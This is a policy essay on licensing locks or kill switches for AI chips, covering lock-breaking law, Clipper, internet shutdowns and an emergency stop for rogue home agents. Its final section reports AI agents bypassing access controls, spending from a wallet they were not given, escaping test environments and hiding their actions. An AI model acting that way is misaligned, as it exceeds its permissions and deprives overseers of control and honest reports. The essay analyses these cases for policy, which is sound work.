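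The time it takes to make a chip also helps attackers. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded even that trend. At the same rate, AI could reliably complete tasks about 34 times as long after two years, Petrie's lower estimate of the time needed to add a licence to new hardware. A lock designed today would face those models when it went on sale and more capable ones after that.

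Manufacturers can use the same models to search for flaws before production. They can keep searching firmware after that and send out repairs, so AI might help them as much as it helps attackers. They can't change permanent code after production, but attackers can search it again with every new model. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by making that code small enough to prove correct mathematically. But such a proof usually holds only if the chip carries out its instructions correctly, and the Xbox One attack worked by physically disturbing the hardware.

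AI will therefore probably shorten the life of firmware licences more than that of locks that can only be broken by physical work on each chip. A model can find a software flaw and write a tool that others copy within hours. It might also discover a physical method, but a skilled person with the right equipment would still have to apply it to each chip.

### The law on breaking locks

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, as well as making tools for doing so or offering them to the public. A first offence carries up to five years in prison if it is wilful and for financial gain. In 2022 a court sentenced a member of Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for unlocking the Switch and other consoles, to 40 months. Sony also sued Hotz over the PlayStation 3, and they later settled.

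The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. According to iClarified, owners have been allowed to jailbreak phones since 2010 and tablets since 2015. Consoles have a much narrower exemption, for repairing the disc drive. Each exemption covers the act of opening a device, but supplying the tools to do it is still banned. Owners may therefore have a right that few of them can use without help, although developers of phone jailbreaks publish their tools openly.

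The DMCA exemption for phones and tablets would not cover a graphics card in a desktop computer. An owner might not need an exemption, because it is unclear whether the DMCA would apply to a chip licence at all. The licence restricts computation, and an open-weight model isn't the chipmaker's copyrighted work. A chipmaker could reply that the lock also protects its copyrighted firmware. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to let a garage-door opener maker use the DMCA against a rival's remote control, because the remote had no real connection with copyright infringement. Another appeals court declined to require such a connection in 2010.

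European law protects similar locks through a 2001 copyright directive. In a 2014 case brought by Nintendo, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive protects only proportionate measures that aim to prevent unauthorised use of copyrighted works. A lock meant only to control AI would be hard to fit into that description.

A government that made chip licences compulsory could avoid these arguments by making it a separate offence to disable one. The law would work best against companies and people who sell unlocking tools, because they have to advertise. Private owners who use the tools would be harder to find, because an unlocked chip that never contacts the authoriser is difficult to tell from one that is switched off.

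## Who would hold the keys and what owners would lose

Owners who can't bypass a chip's lock, or don't want to break the law, depend on the authoriser that signs its licences. But governments can give the authoriser orders, foreign governments can bargain with it, and thieves can hack its systems.

### From the chipmaker to the state

A chipmaker starts with the most control because its chips run only the firmware it signs. Nvidia could write a licence check into that firmware, act as the authoriser itself and later hand that role to somebody else. It might refuse licences for commercial reasons, for instance to owners who breached its terms of use. If Nvidia sold its gaming business, the buyer would probably acquire the signing keys too.

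Nvidia wrote in a 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

A statement like this describes the company's policy, which the company can change, and it can't override a later law. Even if Nvidia wrote the promise into every sales contract, courts generally excuse a company from a contractual duty that a new law forbids, and no Congress can stop a later one from passing such a law. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "The U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

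Owners would be safer if Nvidia could not stop their chips. If no signed update could change a chip, Nvidia would be unable to obey a government order to stop it. But current chips accept signed updates, so a government would only have to make Nvidia write one with a licence check and persuade owners to install it.

It is unclear whether American law already allows such an order. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question. A new statute could resolve most of the uncertainty.

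Governments can also get a company to cooperate without passing a law. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials worried criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a chip that let the government decrypt the calls. The government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the originals. The government also required companies to get a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad, though they could sell it freely at home.

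Nvidia also depends on export licences, and in late 2026 it has little political goodwill. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, two days before his hearing at the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Although the senators were concerned about smuggling to China, not about gaming cards, a company trying to regain the trust of Congress seems unlikely to fight hard for people who own one graphics card.

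### China's reaction, and the risk of theft

A foreign government can pressure a chipmaker by threatening to close its market. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking (TRT World, 2025) and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Trump administration had let H20 sales to China resume only about two weeks earlier (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

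Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

This is good evidence that the prospect of an override can reduce a chipmaker's sales, because nobody had publicly shown that the H20 contained one and the Chip Security Act was only a bill. It is weaker evidence of what foreign buyers would choose for themselves, because the Chinese government told these companies what to avoid and also wants them to buy Chinese chips. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who expect American pressure to speed up the shift to Chinese chips.

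A government with this much leverage might demand a share of the override instead of boycotting the chips. It could ask for its own key, or give the authoriser a list of owners to refuse. No government is publicly known to have asked Nvidia for this, but *AI 2040: Plan A* would openly give China such a power by letting either China or the United States halt data-centre chips. A chip owner in Brazil would then depend on two governments that they could not vote for.

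Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* warns that a cybercriminal who gained control of a kill switch could cut off legitimate users. With expiring licences, a stolen key can only grant permission, so to cut users off, criminals would have to destroy every copy of the key or shut down the signing service. They could then demand a ransom. If home licences lasted a day, the authoriser would have at most a day to pay or restore the service before all home agents stopped.

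### Nvidia's case

Nvidia calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are also in MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems and casino machines, so a mistake or an attack could do damage far beyond AI. The company argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can disable a system, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It adds that established law requires companies to fix weaknesses, not create them.

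Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the feature that lets people erase a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replies that the phone feature is optional software that the user controls. It compares a GPU kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. An expiring licence would be stricter, like a car whose parking brake came on every Monday unless the dealer sent a signal.

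The argument about single points of failure is strong against licences, because even Petrie's thousands of security blocks rely on a small number of keys. Dividing each key among several holders would help. The argument is much weaker against location checks because, as Transformer points out, a timed ping requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest. It published the post in response to China's questions, and Transformer explains that distrust among overseas customers could threaten Nvidia's market share. That is a good reason to check the company's factual claims, though it doesn't make its security arguments wrong. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At the Senate hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

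### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example is Clipper, the chip that AT&T put in its telephone devices. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt calls strongly while still allowing the police to listen. A call worked like this:

1. The two devices agreed on a secret number, the session key, to encrypt the call.
2. Each chip sent a 128-bit field with its serial number, the session key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors.
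3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid checksum.
4. To listen, the police intercepted the field and took the serial number to two agencies, each of which held one part of that chip's key.
5. The police combined the two parts, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that a user could get past the 16-bit checksum by trying random fields until the chip accepted one, since the checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The call would still have strong encryption, but the police would find nothing useful in the field.

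NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It argued that the search took 28 minutes by Blaze's own estimate, too long to wait before a phone call, and that anyone who wanted to avoid the police could buy a different device. NIST also quoted Blaze's statement that the flaw did not let an attacker read anyone's messages.

Nvidia's post gives a misleading impression of Clipper when it mentions flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The best-known flaw, which Blaze found, helped users get around the control and did not expose them to strangers. It is better evidence that users can defeat a control meant to restrict them, as they eventually did with most console locks.

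Clipper supports Nvidia's point about trust more directly. Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could break. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the scheme, which had failed by 1996. However, the scheme was voluntary, so its failure doesn't show what would happen if every chip on sale had to contain a control.

### Open controls and secret backdoors

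Supporters of chip controls can reply to Nvidia that a licence requirement, unlike a secret backdoor, would appear in public law and technical documents, and owners would know about it before buying the chip. CNAS took roughly this position when it proposed operating licences but rejected backdoors.

Clipper shows that announcing a control is not enough. The government announced it in 1993 but kept the cipher and the details of the 128-bit field classified. Blaze could test it easily only because the NSA had given him a sample of a related device and let him publish his results. If the design were fully published, any researcher could look for such mistakes. The supporters' answer is sound on this point, since cryptographers have long held that a good system stays secure when everything except the key is public. The key would still be worth stealing, however.

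Publishing the code for a chip-level control doesn't give owners a way to refuse it. Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as optional, open-source software, but now plans to require it of GPU rental companies outside the United States. Home users would be in a similar position if every new graphics card needed a licence. They could study exactly how the control worked, but would still have to accept it or do without a new card.

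### Dependence on a switch nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests that owners would lose freedom under a licensing scheme even if the authoriser ran it for twenty years and never refused anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if that capacity is never used. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order. The slave can do as he likes only while the master's mood lasts, and has good reason to keep the master happy.

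The owner of a licensed chip has a much milder version of the slave's problem. Someone whose agent is preparing a lawsuit against the chipmaker, or publishing criticism of the government behind the authoriser, might tone it down even if nobody threatened them.

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reject this view of freedom. They argue that another person's power reduces our freedom only to the extent that the person is likely to use it. On their view, the owner's loss could be tiny. If the chance of a wrongful halt were 1 in 1,000 a year and a halt would cost the owner $5,000, the expected loss would be $5 a year, and even a modest gain in safety might justify it. Pettit would say it matters why the chance is low. The owner would be reasonably secure if courts would punish an improper refusal, but if the present authoriser just happened to be tolerant, the next one might not be.

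Pettit's theory doesn't condemn every override. He doesn't count a law's interference as domination if the people affected can contest the law and force the government to respect their interests. An owner also depends on an electricity company, which can cut off the power but usually has to follow rules about when. People who use hosted agents are already more dependent than the owner of a licensed chip would be. OpenAI, for example, can stop a Dot, read its instructions and change its model.

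Police with a warrant can already seize a home computer, but stopping 10,000 home agents this way would require officers at up to 10,000 doors. An authoriser that could identify individual chips could stop the same agents by leaving 10,000 chip numbers out of the next renewal. The effort a raid takes protects people even when the law is weak, and an override would remove that protection.

The loss also depends on what the agent does for its owner. An agent that negotiates a refund or contests a tax bill represents its owner, and it does so less effectively if the other side can disable it. Lawyers also need licences, but a disciplinary body decides whether to suspend them, rather than the opponent in a case, and the client can hire someone else. A chip owner contesting a tax bill would lack that protection if the government collecting the tax could also refuse the chip's licence. The owner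 could still write the appeal without the agent, so the loss would be small for someone who used it occasionally and large for someone who relied on it for everything.

### Chips and controlled medicines

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people greatly exaggerate the threat that chip rules pose to freedom. He wrote *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* in July 2026 to defend Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Critics had called the plan's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander compares them to American rules on controlled medicines such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Under those rules, factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can search.

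These rules annoy doctors and patients a good deal, and Alexander mentions missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the rules. He expects Plan A to make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States and raise prices by perhaps a few per cent, but to have little effect on freedom. He adds that hardly anyone objected when the government made chipmakers check their customers' identities in January 2026.

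The comparison works well for registration and inspections but not for the power to halt chips, which Alexander lists among the plan's rules. Nobody can deactivate a pill after the patient takes it home. A closer equivalent would be a medicine that stopped working unless two governments kept approving it. The shortages he describes would also matter more with licensed chips, because an administrative error could stop equipment people already owned.

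Alexander's main reply is that ordinary people wouldn't own the chips in question. He says an H100 costs $40,000, so anyone whose computer cost less can be sure it doesn't contain one. At current growth rates, he expects consumer hardware to reach the doubling that would trigger Plan A's limits only in the mid-2030s. Even then, he thinks that buyers might at most pay a tax until redesigned chips arrived, and that nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

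### The home workstation

One of Alexander's readers had built a desktop in 2016 from old server parts, which were much cheaper than new hardware of the same power, and feared that a future rule would make such machines impossible to buy or require them to be registered. Alexander's price test doesn't account for such owners, because data-centre chips get cheaper as they age. The same reader worried even more about redesigned consumer chips, and had already chosen AMD graphics cards to avoid Nvidia's mining limiter.

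Others doubted that a chip could be good at games and bad at AI, since both rely on the same kind of arithmetic. Defenders answered that AI chips are far more specialised, and that laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines. Ma and Forzani's simulations suggest that a manufacturer could slow language models much more than graphics, but their throttle would also slow harmless home agents.

The reader with the workstation proposed his own threshold, exempting anything that can run from a normal 120-volt outlet. A standard American circuit can supply about 1,440 watts continuously, enough for three H100 cards at 350 watts each, with 390 watts left for the rest of the computer. Three H100s are well below the limit of 16 in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the reader and the treaty's supporters could agree for now.

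They would not agree for long, because if computing power per watt doubled every two and a half years, the same outlet could run the equivalent of 48 H100s after ten years. For the reader, the rule is meant to allow this growth, because he wants home computers to keep improving. Supporters of the treaty would see it as a loophole.

### The argument over Plan A

A pseudonymous blogger who reviewed Plan A objected more broadly that it would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Owners could keep using their existing models, but home agents could fall behind even if no one interfered with their chips. Anyone who wanted a better agent would have to use a data centre, where governments could monitor the work.

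The blogger considers the plan's limits on how much data AI companies may keep weak. By the blogger's reading, full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, while up to 100 billion H100s' worth could run with no protection. The plan also has elaborate measures to keep China and the United States from abandoning the agreement on chips, but nothing comparable to make either country respect users' privacy.

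A co-author of the plan replied that surveillance would probably be worse under the main alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The co-author also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with privacy protection for much more of the computing. This is a significant concession because those changes would remove much of what home users object to, though the power to halt data-centre chips would remain.

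Another commenter asked how much owners would lose, given how few people run models at home. The blogger compared private AI to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. If many people ran private models, doing so would look less suspicious, and everyone else could switch to one when they needed to. This fits Pettit's view, because an owner who can leave is less dependent even while staying.

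Both sides accept that governments could abuse these powers, and much of their disagreement is about what would happen without the plan. The plan is presented as an alternative to a race in which one company or government ends up controlling the most powerful AI, and a halting power shared between rival countries looks better than that. The readers with workstations compare the plan with 2026, when they can buy a graphics card and run whatever they like. Alexander doubts that this freedom will last. He notes that recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and asks whether companies would still give them away if training cost $10 billion. If good open models are still appearing in 2030, his argument will look much weaker.

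They also disagree about whether the safeguards would survive. Plan A combines its controls with measures to spread power, such as making companies publish their research. Alexander admits that a government might adopt the ban on open weights and leave out the rest. Another critic argues more generally that for any plan that limits everyone's power, there is a similar plan that exempts the people in charge, who would have every reason to prefer it.

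The authors answer that governments could corrupt the alternatives in the same way. That is a fair defence of Plan A against other plans that give governments new powers over AI. It is less convincing to someone deciding whether chips should have an override at all, because leaving it out would prevent governments from misusing it.

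## Internet shutdowns as a model

How governments would use an override on chips is partly guesswork, but most of them already have a similar power over the internet, and the history of internet shutdowns is the best available evidence of what states do with such a power. A shutdown is a deliberate cut or slowdown of people's connections, usually on a government's orders. Shutdowns were once rare, but York (2026) writes in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* that authorities now treat them as a standard response to political tension. Shutdowns would also affect home agents directly if chips needed licences, because a chip that can't reach the authoriser can't renew its licence.

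### An order to a few companies

A government can usually shut down the internet by ordering telecommunications companies to do it. These companies need a state licence to operate, and that licence or national law usually obliges them to follow emergency orders. In many countries, international traffic also enters through a handful of gateways, so an official can disconnect nearly everyone by contacting a few companies.

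The bluntest method is to withdraw routes. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach, and if an operator stops making these announcements, the rest of the world has no path to its customers. The operator can instead leave the routes in place and filter the traffic, which lets it keep chosen websites or customers connected. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by Georgia Tech's monitoring project IODA, traces Iran's move from withdrawing routes in 2019 to filtering traffic in 2025.

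The table shows how the main forms of shutdown would affect an agent. Most of the examples outside Iran come from Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now.

| Form | Example | Agent hosted abroad | Self-hosted agent | Renewing a chip's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blackout | Tanzania, five days around the October 2025 election | Its owner can't reach it | Works offline | Impossible |
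| Mobile networks only | Iran, at night for about two weeks in 2022 | Reachable by fixed line | Works normally on a fixed line | Possible by fixed line |
| Slowed service | Togo, 9 am to midnight from July to early September 2025 | Barely usable | Works, but websites barely load | Probably possible, because the files are small |
| List of permitted sites | Iran in June 2025 | Reachable only if listed | Works offline and with listed sites | Possible only if the authoriser's server is listed |
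| Blocks on particular platforms | Nepal, 26 platforms in September 2025 | Works unless its provider is blocked | Works without those platforms | Possible |

A government could use a list of permitted sites to control licensed chips without holding a key. If a foreign chipmaker issued the licences, the government could keep home computers working by adding the chipmaker's server to the list, or stop them working by leaving it off. Russia already keeps state-approved websites available during shutdowns, according to Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026).

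### 313 shutdowns in a year

Rosson and Anthonio recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19, Iran 11, Tanzania 8 and Iraq 7. The most common triggers included these:

| Trigger | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
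| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. The categories are Access Now's own, and governments often give no reason. Outside India, where the law requires authorities to publish their shutdown orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety.

The total number of shutdowns is a poor measure of severity. Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks counts as one shutdown, and so does a whole exam season in Iraq, although Iraq's six exam shutdowns included 36 separate nationwide cuts. Almost all of India's shutdowns are regional (Internet Society, 2026).

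Of the shutdowns counted, those during exams are the most relevant to concerns about chip-level control, because they suggest that a government that can easily disconnect a country may do so for ordinary reasons. Iraq has cut its internet during national exams every year since 2016 to stop pupils from cheating. In 2025, the cuts lasted about two hours a day.

However, Myanmar and India together account for just over half of the total, and nearly three quarters of the world's countries had no recorded shutdown in 2025. Elected governments do sometimes order shutdowns. Panama, for example, cut internet and mobile service in the province of Bocas del Toro for nearly two weeks during protests over pensions.

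### Egypt in 2011

Shutdowns first drew international scrutiny in 2011, after Egypt and Libya restricted access, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat*. Mass protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers withdrew their routes one after another over about 15 minutes. The timing suggested officials had telephoned each company in turn.

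Vodafone, a British company with a large Egyptian mobile network, said the authorities had ordered all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas and that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Noor, a smaller internet provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Mobile calls returned after about a day, and internet access returned on 2 February. In the meantime, the government used emergency powers to make mobile operators send its text messages.

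The OECD estimated the direct cost of Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 at about $90 million. The shutdown did not keep President Hosni Mubarak in power, and he resigned on 11 February.

### Iran in 2026

Iran's government had fifteen more years of experience when it cut the country off from the internet at eight in the evening on 8 January 2026, during protests over the cost of living. Only about 3% of the networks that IODA tests from abroad still responded. The shutdown also disabled Iran's domestic network and the phone lines of favoured users, which suggests that officials acted in a hurry. Permitted services began to return on 18 January and wider connections between 24 and 27 January, so the blackout lasted nearly 20 days.

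The head of Irancell, a large mobile operator, delayed carrying out the shutdown order for "probably an hour or an hour and a half", according to a cybersecurity expert quoted in L'Orient Today's *Internet in Iran*. Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports that the authorities removed him without telling the South African company that co-owns Irancell.

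A longer blackout began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. It lasted 88 days, until 26 May, and was the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House had recorded. On the day of the reopening, traffic reached only 40% of the year's peak (Cloudflare, 2026).

This time the government carefully chose who stayed connected. Some people had "white SIM cards", mobile lines exempt from filtering. On 10 March the government said it was giving special access to users who could promote its messages (Iran International, *Iran keeps loyal voices online as public faces record internet blackout*, 2026). In April it introduced "Internet Pro", a paid service for approved businesses and academics. One technology worker told AFP that he had to buy it to protect his income (Gulf News, *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*). Filterwatch's *From the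 Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) traces the scheme to years of earlier policy and describes it as a prototype for Iran's future internet.

Some Iranians could bypass the operators by satellite. An activist quoted by Michigan Public (2026) estimated that Iranians had about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. That is roughly one for every 1,800 people. SpaceX apparently waived its fee in January. Owning a terminal is punishable by six months to two years in prison, and some users in Tehran lost up to 40% of their data to jamming, according to Euronews (2026).

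On 30 September a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis because cutting the internet would no longer work. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets this mainly as an attempt to discourage buyers, because a power cut would also stop hospitals and the government's own offices, while terminals with batteries might stay online. The remark is still good evidence that officials notice when an internet shutdown cannot stop a technology, as it cannot stop a self-hosted agent, and that they then consider cruder measures.

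### Whether shutdowns calm unrest

Research gives governments little reason to think that shutdowns prevent unrest. *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2014) found that protests in Cairo spread to more parts of the city after the 2011 blackout. It argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went outside to find out what was happening. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that violent protest tended to increase after shutdowns in India, while the effect on peaceful protest was less clear.

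According to Rosson and Anthonio, the Nepalese government's ban on 26 social media platforms in September 2025 set off mass protests in which more than 75 people died. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

None of this proves that shutdowns cause violence, because governments tend to impose them when they already expect trouble. Iran also appears to be a counterexample. L'Orient Today reports that documented protests there fell from over 100 to zero. But security forces were killing protesters at the time, which could have stopped the protests even without a blackout, and protests are much harder to document when nobody can upload a video.

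A shutdown that calms no one can still serve a government, for example by hiding what its forces do. Rosson and Anthonio link 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 to killings, torture or other grave abuses. Evidence that a switch fails at its stated purpose may therefore do little to discourage its use.

### Courts and laws

Courts have restrained some shutdowns, but usually too late to help the people affected. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, a group of West African states, ruled that Senegal had acted unlawfully when it cut access in 2023. It was the fourth shutdown case the court had heard since 2020. Seven organisations have challenged shutdowns in Kenya's High Court, and Bangladesh has proposed a law that would forbid them under any circumstances. Bangladesh's proposal followed a change of government, so it may reflect the new leaders' memories of past shutdowns and be a poor guide to how a future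 government would behave under pressure.

Legal rules in India have limited internet shutdowns without ending them. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the government must publish shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely, and later rules capped each order at 15 days. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017 but more than any other country except Myanmar. The 15-day cap is more than twice as long as a weekly chip licence would last.

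An Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two of his former ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds for the 2011 shutdown. A higher court cancelled the fine in 2018.

### A seven-day licence in a twenty-day blackout

An internet shutdown cuts owners off from their hosted agents. One of OpenAI's Dots might carry on with its last instructions in an American data centre, but its owner in a city without internet couldn't read its messages or correct it. A self-hosted agent would lose access to email and the web but could still translate, draft letters, search its owner's files and answer questions from what its model had learned in training. An activist in Myanmar told Access Now that when someone falls ill during a shutdown, villagers have to send a motorcyclist for help. If the electricity was on, an agent on a local computer could at least suggest first aid.

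An authority that could halt chips could take away this remaining use as well. Expiring licences might do so even if nobody intended it. Suppose a home GPU needs a new licence every seven days, its owner renewed it just before a 20-day blackout, and the computer stays on throughout:

| Day of the blackout | Hosted agent | Self-hosted, no licence needed | Self-hosted, seven-day licence |
|---|---|---|---|
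| 1 to 7 | Out of reach | Works offline | Works offline |
| 8 to 20 | Out of reach | Works offline | Stopped |
| After reconnection | Back in reach | Works online | Works online after renewal |

The owner loses 13 days of use. In general,

days lost = length of the blackout − days left on the licence

when the blackout is the longer of the two. If computers renewed only when their licences ran out, the average machine would have three and a half days left at the start and would lose 16.5. About a seventh of the machines would stop on each of the first seven days. In Iran's 88-day blackout, even a freshly renewed machine would have been idle for 81 days.

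Shorter blackouts would do less harm if computers renewed their licences early. Tanzania's blackout lasted five days, so a computer that renewed its seven-day licence every day would have kept working throughout. If computers renewed only when their licences expired, about 71% (five sevenths) would have stopped before the connection returned. Early renewal can't help the people of Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea that has had no internet since July 2024. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

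If the licence counted operations instead of days, an allowance for seven days of continuous use could last 21 days on a chip that worked eight hours a day, just longer than the blackout. But with Petrie's embedded design, an owner who shut the computer down on the first night would lose the allowance, and therefore the agent, until the internet came back.

One satellite terminal could in principle renew the licences of a whole neighbourhood. A thousand requests of 160 kilobytes each total 160 megabytes and take about two minutes to send at 10 megabits a second. In Iran, the terminal's owner would risk prison by doing this. An American authoriser would also probably refuse to renew licences for chips in Iran because of US sanctions, so accidental stoppages are more likely in countries where Nvidia can sell freely.

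### Where the comparison breaks down

Internet operators have staff, equipment and licences in the country they serve. Iran could replace the head of Irancell within days, but it has no comparable power over Nvidia. Most governments would have to bargain with a foreign chipmaker or its government, or require chips sold locally to use a local authoriser. Their citizens would be in much the same position as Iranian Starlink users, who relied on an American company to avoid their own government's operators. The title of The Space Review's *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* reflects that dependence. American owners would be closer to Vodafone's customers in Egypt, because the company is in their country and their own government can give it orders.

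A chip switch could also be more selective. An operator can cancel one critic's phone line, but the critic can borrow a neighbour's connection. If licences identified individual chips, a refusal would apply to the critic's GPU wherever it was plugged in. At least one government already sorts people during a shutdown, using white SIM cards to choose who stays connected. With a chip switch, it could instead refuse a few hundred licences and leave everyone else's chips running.

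Outsiders would find a chip-level shutdown much harder to detect than an internet shutdown. IODA tests about 4.2 million blocks of internet addresses at least once every ten minutes, so it can detect a national blackout almost at once. No monitor of this kind would detect 500 graphics cards whose licenses failed to renew, and some of their owners might assume the cards were faulty.

Halting personal agents would also cost less than an internet blackout. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) relays an estimate that the second Iranian blackout cost the economy about $40 million a day, or roughly $3.5 billion over 88 days. Such costs can restrain a government. In 2022, Iran limited its nightly shutdowns to mobile networks, partly to spare the economy. If each home agent were worth $5 a day to its owner, halting 100,000 of them would cost $500,000 a day, one-eightieth of the blackout's estimated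 daily cost. The smaller cost would also give a government less reason to end the halt quickly.

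## An emergency stop for rogue self-hosted agents

The best argument for building an override despite these dangers is that it could stop a rogue AI. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) calls an AI system rogue if it operates outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. If such an agent ran on a home computer, outsiders might be able to stop it only through the chip.

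### Why the chip might be the last resort

When a hosted agent misbehaves, its provider can suspend it, read what it did and change how it works. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

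Nobody could impose such changes on a self-hosted agent or recall its open weights. The owner could install monitoring software, but an agent with enough access to the computer could delete it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that some OpenAI agents escaped restricted test environments and tampered with company systems, and that some tried to conceal their behaviour. An agent that had taken over a home computer's operating system still couldn't sign a licence for its own GPU, because the private key would be stored elsewhere. Unless it found a flaw in the lock, it would stop when the licence ran out.

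The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the world should build the means to stop AI before it needs them. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch", and says even people who doubt the danger of extinction have reasons to want one. The agenda is mainly about advanced AI projects, but the point about timing also applies to self-hosted agents, since a chip sold without an override may stay in use for ten years.

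How urgent this is depends on how dangerous current models are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that question for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than their safeguards or training. If METR is right, there will be less reason for reassurance as models improve, and open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best. However, the review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's own report.

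All this is indirect evidence about home agents. The agents in these incidents ran under a company's supervision, often in tests, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also studied agents used inside AI companies. The incidents show that agents sometimes break rules and hide it, but none involved a home agent that only a chip stop could have halted.

### Four conditions

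A chip stop would work against a rogue agent only if:

1. The agent runs on a chip that has the mechanism.
2. Someone notices the problem in time.
3. The stop takes effect before the agent copies itself elsewhere.
4. Enough other chips have the mechanism to leave a copy few places to run.

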